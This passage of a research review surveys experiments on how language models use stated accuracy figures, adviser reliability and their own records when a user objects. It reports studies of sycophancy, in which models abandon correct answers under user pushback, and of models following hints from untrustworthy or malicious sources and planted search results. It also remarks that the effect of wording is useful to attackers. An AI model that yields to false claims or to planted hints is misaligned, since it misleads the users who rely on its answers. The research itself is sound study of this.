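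### A stated percentage or a list of outcomes

An accuracy table condenses hundreds of graded answers into one percentage, but an operator could instead list the individual results (right, right, wrong, right). Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used biased coins to test both ways of conveying a rate in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They tested open models with at most 12 billion parameters, including base models, which have only learned to continue text, and models further trained to follow instructions.

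One test of whether models use a stated percentage began each prompt with "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The test measured the probability that the model assigned to "heads" and to "tails" as the next word, averaged over 50 wordings. A model that used the stated percentage would give "heads" a probability of X%. The base models gave it roughly 60% to 80% whatever X was, so when X was 20 they could be off by 50 points. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100. Among models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones did not do substantially better.

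Gupta and colleagues gave the model a series of past flips from a biased coin. Just three flips brought its predictions noticeably closer to the true rate, though even 100 did not make them exact. The researchers conclude that examples outweigh an explicit statement of the bias. Lists of flips did work better than statements, but the researchers mostly tested the two in separate prompts. The results therefore don't show which the model would follow if a prompt stated 90% reliability and then listed results that were right only 60% of the time.

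The finding suggests that a list of past outcomes could influence a model more than a summary percentage. A list brings its own problem, however, because these models gave too much weight to the end of it. The standard Bayesian method starts with some imaginary flips, *α* heads and *β* tails, which represent the initial belief. After *k* heads in *n* real flips, the estimated chance of heads is

(*α* + *k*)/(*α* + *β* + *n*).

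Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to 7 heads in 10 flips gives 8/12, or 67%, regardless of the order of the flips.

To see whether models follow this rule, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. The rule fitted the models' predictions better when the researchers multiplied the old counts by a factor *γ* before adding each new flip. If *γ* is 1, every flip counts equally. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B.

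After a long list, the latest result has a share 1 − *γ* of the total weight, which is 9% for the tuned Mistral model and 53% for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, whose *γ* was 0.47. If a model with the same *γ* as the Llama model read 400 graded history answers, of which only the last was wrong, it would estimate its accuracy at about 47%, though its actual accuracy on the list was 99.75%. A summary percentage avoids this particular error.

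Some discounting made sense in the experiment because the coin changed halfway through. But *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that models' predictions are sensitive to the order of examples more generally. An operator who uses a list should shuffle it and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

These experiments measured the next-word probabilities of small models that had no chance to reason first. A strong model could count the results in a list or calculate with a stated percentage. The coin-flip results are therefore a reason to test both formats, especially on small models, but they don't justify assuming that percentages fail. Separate experiments have tested how models respond when a prompt states the accuracy of another source.

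### One record or several

The way an operator divides up a record may also affect how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave small open models passages for and against a claim and measured the probability of the answer that one side supported. Splitting 160 words from a single source on that side into four records, without changing the words or their order, raised the probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging the words of four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

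Part of this seems to come from the extra labels and separators that come with additional records. When Liu and colleagues kept those the same and changed only how many slots contained text, the effects were still positive in all 16 comparisons, ranging from 0.6 to 13 points.

The direction of the effect was less consistent with invented product descriptions. Splitting one source's text raised that source's influence by 10 to 27 points on three models but lowered it by 4 points on Mistral-7B. When four independent sources were merged for Qwen3-8B, their side lost 41 points with the records in one order and gained 50 points with the order reversed.

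One row reading "376 of 400" contains the same evidence about overall accuracy as four quarterly rows reading "94 of 100". A model that weighted each row separately would give more weight to the four rows than to the single row. Liu and colleagues used passages of prose rather than accuracy figures, so nobody knows how large this effect would be for a table. The effect might also help explain the coin-flip result, since a list presents each outcome as a separate item.

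### Whether training helps

Training can improve a language model's probabilistic reasoning. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a recommendation task in which a model must infer a user's preferences from their choices over several interactions. Without special training, the models fell far short of the Bayesian standard. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often relied on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the predictions of a system that applied Bayes' theorem to the same choices. The models improved greatly and carried the skill over to new domains.

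The models were learning to copy the best guess based on the evidence available at the time, even when that guess later turned out to be wrong. The same approach would suit accuracy tables. A developer could generate thousands of invented tables and objections, calculate the right decision for each, and train a model to imitate those decisions. In some examples, the model would learn to keep an answer that happened to be wrong, because the figures favoured it.

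Qiu and colleagues taught models to infer a user's preferences from behaviour. That task is closer to learning one's accuracy from a list of results than to using a percentage given in a prompt, and it is uncertain whether the skill would transfer to the latter.

### Base rates that nobody asks about

A model could solve every textbook base-rate problem and still not apply a base rate to its own answer without being asked. In all the tests above, the model is asked for an estimate, a prediction or a choice between answers, and none concerns the model's own record. In a deployed system, the user might write only "No, it was 1658". Before it can calculate anything, the model has to identify the history row of its table as the relevant one and treat the figure as evidence about the answer it has just given.

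The closest evidence comes from another of Vitali and Banaji's experiments. The models read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, then chose, without giving numbers, whether the man was less likely, equally likely or more likely than the woman to be a doctor. Both models answered "equally likely" in all 210 of their trials, as did 93% of 199 people. The models also gave low ratings to a person who said the man was more likely. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the same models used the difference between men and women when asked for estimates.

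A simpler explanation is that "equally likely" is the correct answer, because both people are certainly doctors if no nurse performs surgery, as the models had estimated in the other experiment. The version about people who carve a pig, put out a fire or pour concrete is a better test, since people outside those trades sometimes do these things. The base rate should matter there, yet both models still rated the person who used the base rate below the midpoint of the scale. However, the rating combined accuracy and intelligence with fairness and justness. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers train models specifically to avoid social stereotypes, so the low ratings may reflect that training more than any general neglect of base rates.

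A direct test would change only the reliability figure in the table, for example from 94% to 38%, and keep the question, the model's answer and the user's objection the same. The prompt would not mention probability. If the model kept its answer equally often in both cases, it would not be using the figure. Researchers could then ask the same model to calculate its chance of being right. A correct calculation would show that the model could do the arithmetic but did not apply it unprompted.

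## Experiments that tell a model how accurate another source is

In the experiments closest to giving a model an accuracy table, researchers show the model an answer from another source that contradicts its own, and tell it what percentage of the time that source is right. The model then has to use the percentage to decide whether to keep its answer or accept the other one, which is half of what it would have to do with a table.

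### An adviser that does not exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They set the wrong options far enough from the truth that the model would get about 75% right. In a second prompt, they told Gemma that another language model trained on the same data had also answered, and gave this adviser's accuracy on such questions, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. The researchers had invented the adviser, along with its accuracy and its answer.

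The adviser could agree with Gemma, disagree, or have its answer blanked out, and Gemma's own first answer could be visible or blanked out. With six stated accuracies for the adviser, that made 36 combinations, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match its real accuracy. Bayes' theorem combines that confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy to give the confidence Gemma should have ended up with.

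Gemma changed its answer more often when the disagreeing adviser's stated accuracy was higher, whether its earlier answer was visible or hidden. But it changed its answer much less often when the earlier answer was visible (39.2% of the time, averaged over all the stated accuracies) than when it was hidden (85.0%).

When the answer was hidden, Gemma deferred to the adviser much too easily. On a two-option question, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer, so an adviser who is right half the time should never make the model switch. The next table compares that rule with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

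| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The thresholds rise with the stated accuracy, as they should, but all three are far too high. Some of the switching was noise, because Gemma's answers were partly random. The published averages imply that it changed about 12% of its hidden answers when it had no advice.

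Kumaran and colleagues also compared the change in Gemma's confidence with the change implied by Bayes' theorem. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, and supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much. For example, suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall by 17 points, to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the fall were 2.58 times as large, its confidence would drop to 37% and it would switch.

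Showing Gemma its first answer produced the opposite error, overconfidence. When the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma had learned nothing new, yet its final confidence was 21 points too high on average. After allowing for this boost, the researchers found that Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice as much weight as it should have. The two errors largely cancelled, so under opposing advice Gemma's final confidence was only 9 points too high on average when its first answer was visible, compared with 30 points too low when it was hidden.

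The visible condition is more realistic, because an ordinary chat leaves the model's earlier reply in the context. But the small average error in that condition isn't very reassuring, because it comes from two biases that offset each other. A prompt that corrected only the excessive weight on objections would make the model too stubborn, and one that corrected only the boost would make it too compliant.

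Further experiments narrowed down the source of the boost. On the trivial task of picking the even number out of two, Gemma changed its visible answer 8.8% of the time, but 74.5% of the time when the researchers had swapped in a wrong answer, so it wasn't just copying itself. The boost also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. It disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the boost depended on the answer being presented as Gemma's own.

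Two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, also stuck more closely to answers they could see. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, but the researchers couldn't test o1-preview for this because they had no access to its probabilities. DeepSeek 7B, a small open model, answered the questions about as well but did not follow the adviser.

### How far a percentage should move an answer

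Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested how strongly a model responds to a wider range of accuracy figures, including figures for sources that are worse than guessing. They used four-option exam questions and told the model that an independent predictor was right with a given probability and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. They then told the model the predictor's choice, which might be right or wrong.

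That description is complete enough for an exact calculation. Let *r* be the predictor's accuracy. If option C is correct, the predictor names C with probability *r*. If another option is correct, it names C with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The odds of C should therefore be multiplied by the ratio of the two, and the log-odds should change by

log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)).

The result is zero at 25% accuracy, which is chance on four options, so the prediction should make no difference. Below 25% the result is negative, because the prediction is evidence against the option it names. If a model gives option C a 50% chance, a prediction of C should raise that to 98% if the predictor has 95% accuracy, and lower it to 14% if the predictor has 5% accuracy.

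Guo and colleagues tested nine stated accuracies on Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, two very small open models that reasoned before answering. For each model, they used 200 questions and sampled 200 answers per question at each accuracy. The table shows the average change in log-odds for eight of the nine accuracies. The "fits" columns give the stated accuracy that would have justified each change.

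| Stated accuracy | Correct change | Qwen's change | Fits | Gemma's change | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | 71% | +1.72 | 65% |
| 1% | −3.50 | +2.83 | 85% | +1.68 | 64% |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | 81% | +1.52 | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | 83% | +1.59 | 62% |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | 86% | +1.61 | 63% |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | 90% | +1.68 | 64% |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | 95% | +1.91 | 69% |
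| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | 96% | +2.10 | 73% |

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have moved the log-odds by 5.89. It moved them by 1.46 in Qwen (25% of the correct amount) and by 0.40 in Gemma (7%). Gemma behaved as if every predictor were right 60% to 73% of the time, regardless of the stated accuracy. Qwen gave the 95% predictor almost exactly the right weight but treated the 5% predictor as if it were right 81% of the time. Both models followed a predictor more when its stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

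The main failure was with low accuracy figures. Both models moved towards a predictor's choice even when the prompt described the predictor as always wrong. They could move away from an option when the prompt said that a professor thought it was *not* the answer, which lowered the option's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But they did not infer that a predictor with 5% accuracy almost rules out the option it chooses.

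Describing a source as untrustworthy in words also failed to cancel the influence of its suggestion. An answer attributed to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still gained 0.44 in both models, when the gain should have been zero or negative. This was far less than the gain when the answer was attributed to "my dog" (2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma) or a professor (3.86 and 3.42). When the researchers put a hint inside a mock search result, an explicit warning not to trust it cut the gain by one or two units but left it well above zero.

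Under Bayes' theorem, a source with a fixed accuracy should add the same log-odds to an option however likely the option seemed beforehand. In these two models and a third, SmolLM3-3B, a hint from a professor, a friend or a dog did add a roughly constant amount, on average, to options that started between 10% and 90%, although the size of that amount was incorrect.

Training may be responsible for the pattern in Qwen and Gemma. Guo and colleagues gave a toy model hints from an informative source and a useless one, and rewarded it equally for following either. The model began to follow the useless source, though it still followed the informative one more. This result shows that such training could produce the pattern, but doesn't show that it did so in Qwen and Gemma.

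Models also overrate poor advisers when judging them from experience. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 kept running estimates of six advisers' reliability. The estimates fell as the advisers misled the models more often, but stayed above the advisers' real accuracy when misleading advice was common.

### Frontier models follow the figure too

Neither of those studies tested a current frontier model with a stated accuracy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers gave each model questions it had answered correctly on its own, taken from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with up to ten options per question. They added a sentence in favour of the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most plausible, and measured how often the tested model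 adopted that option.

In one experiment, the sentence came from a source that was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's accuracy rose, which shows that they respond in the right direction. But the experiment tested only three accuracy levels and didn't calculate the ideal response, so it can't show whether they respond by the right amount.

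Adopting the wrong answer can be reasonable here, too. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 90% chance of being correct and the option endorsed by the source 2%. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong options, its endorsement multiplies the odds of that option by 81. This raises the option's chance to 62%, so the model should switch, even though the experimenters know the option is wrong. If the source is right only 50% of the time, the chance rises to 16%, and the model should keep its own answer.

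They also varied who made the claim, in prompts that gave no figures. Experts, textbooks and several sources in agreement moved the models much more than the user's opinion did, and the user's opinion moved them more than an unnamed third party's. When the user and a more trustworthy source gave different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

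A tool that returned the answer directly was among the most persuasive sources. Yet most models moved nearly as far when the user merely reported that a tool had returned it. The wording of a claim seems to carry most of the weight and the channel rather little, which matters for anyone who hopes that a model will trust an accuracy figure because of where it appears in the context. (It also matters to an attacker.)

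The models probably did not yield to the user's false claims just to please the user. In another experiment, the researchers told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on it. This result is mildly encouraging for accuracy tables, because better information about reliability might help a model that gives the user's claim too much weight as evidence but would do little for one that yields to win approval.

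### Resisting users and resisting good evidence

A model may rarely yield to users because it is reluctant to change its answers at all. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer from the user with how often they adopted one from a trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool result. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was right and the suggested one was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

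| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 scores much better than Sonnet 5 on the usual measure of sycophancy, but it hardly distinguished between the two kinds of source. Its gap was 6 points, against 20 for Sonnet 5. It also rejected most of the well-supported suggestions, including many that would have corrected its mistakes. Operators want neither model's behavior. Among the other models compared, too, those that yielded less to users learned less from good sources.

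The same thing happened in attempts to reduce sycophancy within a single model. These attempts used system prompts that warned only about the user's opinions and, in two open models, direct changes to internal activity. The models became less likely to adopt what the user said, but also what trustworthy sources said, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones). An operator who adds "hold your answer on history questions" to a prompt may therefore also make the model less willing to accept a correction from an encyclopedia.

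Yielding to users and accepting corrections from trustworthy sources appear to depend on some of the same weights, but not all. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights out of billions to zero, chosen only for their part in yielding to users. The models became less sycophantic and kept nearly all of their general ability, but they also accepted fewer corrections from trustworthy sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with trustworthy sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples.

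Training can teach a model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, at least in a small model and a narrow task. In *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), a source contradicted Qwen2.5-7B's answers to two-option questions and stated its own reliability. The model was supposed to switch only if that reliability was higher than the probability it should have already assigned to its own answer. The researchers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies that followed this rule. After training, the model required a higher reliability to switch when its starting position was stronger. In the test, it accepted the reliable sources and rejected the unreliable ones, used the stated reliability rather than the source's prestige, and handled reliability values that had not appeared in training.

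Preference training of this kind is an ordinary part of developing a chat model, so the result weakens the case that a model must become less open to evidence in order to resist users. It also shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to compare a stated figure with its own prior. But the task supplied unusually clean probabilities, and nobody has shown that a model can still do this in open conversation, where the user gives no reliability figure.

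### The same source can help one model and hurt another

The value of advice depends both on the adviser's accuracy and on how well the model would have done without the advice. Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured the effect of the second factor in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models, nine of which took the main arithmetic test. In a typical case, the model is told that a calculator reported 137 and has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127.

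Three quantities settle whether a source is worth having. Let *G* be the model's accuracy on its own, *P*₊ its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and *P*₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. If the source is right with probability *r*, the model's accuracy with it is *rP*₊ + (1 − *r*)*P*₋. This is higher than *G* when *r* is above

(*G* − *P*₋)/(*P*₊ − *P*₋),

as long as correct suggestions do the model more good than wrong ones. Kawada and Kellis call this threshold the reliability frontier.

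On questions that models answered correctly 76.3% of the time on their own, a wrong suggestion close to the truth cut accuracy to 22.4%. If a correct suggestion raised accuracy to 95% (an invented figure), the source would have to be right more than 74% of the time to help. On questions that models almost never answered correctly, the same kind of wrong suggestion raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, so even a source that was always slightly wrong would help. Presumably this is because a near miss shows roughly where the answer lies.

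The frontier rose with competence in all nine models. It was below zero in eight of them on questions the model got right about 10% of the time. In four models it had passed 100% by 80% competence, so no source of this kind could help on average, however reliable. For every model, a source of almost any fixed reliability helped on some questions and hurt on others, so a rule such as "follow this adviser because it is right 80% of the time" is never the best one available.

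Always consulting another source may not be a bad rule. Kawada and Kellis calculated how simple rules would affect accuracy when the source is right 80% of the time, assuming an even spread of question difficulty. Compared with consulting the source only when it helps, always consulting it lowered accuracy by 0 to 9.5 percentage points, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. Most of the benefit came from having a good source, and much less came from knowing when to ignore it.

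The formula assumes that the model reacts the same way whatever the source's true reliability, so it describes a model that has not been given a reliability figure. A model that weighed all its evidence correctly would never do worse on average for hearing a suggestion, because it would discount the bad ones. The harm comes from following suggestions that the model's own knowledge should have outweighed. An accuracy table could in principle reduce that harm, but Kawada and Kellis measured competence separately for each question, by sampling 48 answers to it, and a single row of a table may cover questions on both sides of the frontier.

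They also found that the models gave too little weight to their own initial view. A correct calculation counts a model's starting log-odds in full, but the nine models gave them a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, for example, a model that initially favours its own answer over another by 10 to 1 acts as if the odds were about 2.5 to 1, even before it takes the suggestion into account. This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that opposing advice moves models too far.

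Kawada and Kellis's result seems to conflict with that of Guo and colleagues, in whose small models the starting log-odds counted almost in full. This may be because Guo and colleagues let their models reason at length and recorded the final answers, while Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities at the point where the answer was due. No study has run both measurements on the same models, so this explanation is a guess.

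The channel affected these models more than it affected the frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested. All nine models gave their own view less weight when the suggestion came as tool output (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came in a user's message (0.30 to 0.85). Within a user's message, "My calculator showed" persuaded every model more often than "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points.

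How persuasive a source's errors are depends on more than a single figure can capture. Gemma-4-31B accepted a suggested wrong answer 65.4% of the time when the suggestion was its own most common mistake, and 6.4% of the time when it was a comparable wrong answer. The model is therefore much more likely to accept errors from a user who shares its misconceptions than from another user with the same overall accuracy.

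A model can also adopt a suggestion that it is able to recognize as wrong. On logic puzzles where a proposed solution is easy to check, Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution when asked to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle and given the solution as a suggestion. A model might likewise calculate correctly what a 38% record implies and then ignore the result when a user objects.

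### Whether size makes the response proportionate

Guo and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters because they needed up to 500 answers to each question under each condition. Their exact numbers should not be applied to frontier models, which are far larger. However, the evidence suggests that size alone does not solve the problem.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested how much weight nine open models, with between 8 and 397 billion parameters, gave to earlier evidence about a biased coin. They showed each model the earlier evidence, added new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses had the same weight as the earlier evidence. Ideally, 64 earlier tosses would have the same weight as 64 new ones. When the models saw the earlier tosses as a list, they gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses, depending on the model. When they saw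 a summary of the counts instead, the range was 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary about the same weight whether it covered 8 tosses or 64. Such a model would benefit little from an accuracy table that listed how many questions each percentage was based on.

In another condition, Li and colleagues gave the model the coin's bias through a source whose past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. The wording of the question strongly affected the results. Under one question, the model kept to the reported rate however many new tosses it saw, while under another question with the same correct answer, it gave that rate as much weight as 54 tosses.

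Reasoning first brought the models close to the correct weighting, which increasing their size had not done. When models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67, in either form. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that a small model combined evidence much worse when it could not reason first. Shapira and colleagues' prompts asked only for the letter of the chosen option, so their results describe frontier models answering immediately. The same models might weigh a stated accuracy more carefully if they worked through it first.

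Another study of large models also tested whether they adjust their probabilities in the right direction. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 configurations of models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each was asked for the probability of a conclusion before and after being given a sentence that made it more or less likely. All 15 changed their probabilities in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. For 13 of them, the change was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something learned. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but the test has no standard for how large the discount should be.

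Models of nearly every size tend to give more weight to more accurate sources, with DeepSeek 7B the exception. Errors in how much weight they give are well documented only in small and medium-sized models and in GPT-4o. A frontier model with time to reason can probably calculate the right weight when asked.

Two models of the same size can also differ considerably. In Kawada and Kellis's study, Llama-3.1-70B adopted 34,564 suggested answers on word problems, and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, adopted 25,322. An operator therefore has to test the model it uses and retest after each update.

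### From an adviser's record to the model's own

A model that used an adviser's accuracy figure perfectly might still misuse its own, because the two require different calculations. An adviser's answer is new evidence, but the model's own record overlaps with the confidence it already has.

These experiments also give the model its opponent's accuracy and leave it to estimate its own, whereas an accuracy table gives the model its own accuracy and leaves it to estimate the user's. Models may estimate the user's accuracy poorly. Jhang cites a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. A model with an excellent table could still yield to the user too often because it overestimates the user's accuracy.

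Kumaran and colleagues' results give a more specific reason for caution, since Gemma treated an answer differently when it belonged to another model. An operator could try to use this by asking the model the question again in a fresh context and presenting its earlier answer and the user's as the views of two outside sources, each with a stated accuracy. That would remove the boost that comes from seeing its own answer. But the boost also held back the excessive weight the model gave to objections, so the model might yield more than before. Nobody seems to have tried this with two stated accuracies.

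In an ordinary conversation, where the earlier answer stays visible, the low accuracy figures in a table are probably the hardest to get a model to use. At 94%, the model only has to keep an answer it is already inclined to keep, but at 38% it has to overcome the confidence it gains from seeing that answer. Guo and colleagues' models also handled low figures worst, and kept following sources whose stated accuracy was too low to justify it. If the same weakness applies to a model's own record, a table will help the model keep good answers more than it helps it give up bad ones.

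## Experiments that give a model information about its own record

No published study appears to have given a model its accuracy, either overall or by domain, before measuring how it responds to objections. Some of the closest experiments challenge a model's answers without giving it a record. Others show a model its past results, or state the chance that its answer is right, but measure its confidence or its willingness to answer instead.

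### Objections without a record

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) provides a formula for when challenging a model does more good than harm. The researchers asked Qwen models four-option questions, challenged each answer without offering any evidence, and let the model reply before recording its final choice. Let *c* be the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after a challenge, and *k* the share of right answers that it drops. A model with a starting accuracy of *a* loses *ak* and gains (1 − *a*)*c*, so the challenge raises accuracy only if *a* is below

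*c*/(*c* + *k*).

The formula explains why the models in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* lost accuracy. They corrected about 44% of their wrong answers when challenged and dropped about 13% of their right ones. At those rates, challenges lower accuracy if it starts above 77%, and theirs started at 89%. Challenging every answer at the same rates would raise accuracy in the invented tax row from 38% to about 60% and lower it in the history row from 94% to about 84%. Real tax questions would gain less, because a model that drops a wrong date can still replace it with another wrong one.

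Both rates depend on how much the model can write before it commits to an answer. With replies of at most 96 tokens (a few sentences), challenges lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points in the three Qwen settings. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, they raised it by 3.8 to 5.7 points, mainly because the models corrected more of their mistakes. A break-even point calculated for short replies therefore doesn't apply to long ones.

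*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the model's own stated confidence in much the same way as a figure from an accuracy table. The agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply, so an objection can't influence the confidence figure. It then keeps its answer, checks it, asks a question or fixes it, depending on that confidence and on how detailed the reply is. An operator could adjust the figure using the model's record in that domain, but nobody seems to have tried this.

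A model's general beliefs about itself can also affect how readily it yields to pushback. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained such beliefs into small models. For two kinds of belief, the training shifted the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B switched its answer after pushback by 19 to 37 points, but the rates for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B hardly changed. The training instilled general beliefs rather than percentages, so the result is little evidence of how a model would respond to a figure such as 38%.

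### Nine contracts and their outcomes

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment on what models learn from their own failures. The researchers first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

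The researchers then offered each model a sequence of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted had to do the task, winning a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. A model that declined won and lost nothing. Earlier offers, decisions, submitted code and outcomes stayed in the context, along with the running profit. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and they ran 512 such sequences.

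Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its estimates of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at identifying which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Among the other models, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits most, again with only slight gains in identifying solvable tasks. After nine contracts, every model still predicted success more than half of the time, although its record contained about as many failures as successes.

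Declining more contracts isn't profitable in itself. Let *s* be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and *f* the share of unsolvable ones. Half of the contracts are solvable, so the expected profit per contract is

(*s* − *f*)/2 dollars.

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract or a random half of them. If it accepts 60% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 10 cents per contract, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents. The Sonnet models could already partly distinguish the two kinds of task, but they gained little from this while they accepted most offers. They profited after seeing their record because it made them more selective.

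The same limit applies when users object to an answer. If a model is told that it is right on 38% of tax questions and becomes more willing to abandon its tax answers, it will abandon some correct ones too. How many depends on how well it can already tell its sound tax answers from its guesses, and the 38% figure doesn't improve that ability.

The experiment also shows that asking a model for its confidence is a poor way to check whether a record has affected it. Sonnet 3.5 changed its decisions much more than its confidence estimates, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high.

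Experience within a single task did not reliably reduce overconfidence either. In another test, ten models worked through 500 software-repair tasks and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

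The newest models in the contract experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before estimating their chance of success. Current models that reason before estimating may learn more from nine outcomes than these models did.

### Changing caution and telling cases apart

A record can greatly improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, then sampled 100 answers per question to find how often they were correct. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's estimates had an average squared error of 0.467, roughly equivalent to being off by 68 percentage points every time. Random estimates would have had an error of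 0.311. Correcting the model's estimates with a curve fitted to past results reduced the error to 0.027, equivalent to about 16 points.

The curve replaces each stated confidence with the model's past success rate at that confidence. It can lower every estimate and merge neighbouring ones, but it can never reverse their order. If Qwen3-8B was more confident about a question it usually gets wrong than about one it usually gets right, the correction can't fix that. On questions that a model nearly always misses, giving a low estimate every time is enough to keep the error small.

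An accuracy table can do more than such a curve, because accuracy differs between its rows. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and tax questions, gets 94% of the history questions and 38% of the tax questions right, and uses those percentages as its confidence. A randomly chosen right answer then has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 65% of the time, and the two tie 33% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.81, well above the chance level of 0.5. All of this discrimination comes from the difference between the two subjects, so the AUROC among the tax questions alone is 0.5.

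Barkan and colleagues' experiment could not show this benefit, because all its contracts came from one collection of programming tasks. It tested the effect of a single overall record, and an operator should expect about the same effect from a table with only one row. An operator who tests a table with several rows should measure discrimination within each domain as well as overall, because a model can score well overall and still be unable to tell its right tax answers from its wrong ones.

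### A replay of past confidence

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put a model's own accuracy in its prompt and measured its confidence rather than its responses to objections. Each model first played a 50-round quiz with questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. In each round it chose one of four options and stated a confidence *p*. It then received 30 log₂(4*p*) points if right and 30 log₂(4(1 − *p*)/3) if wrong.

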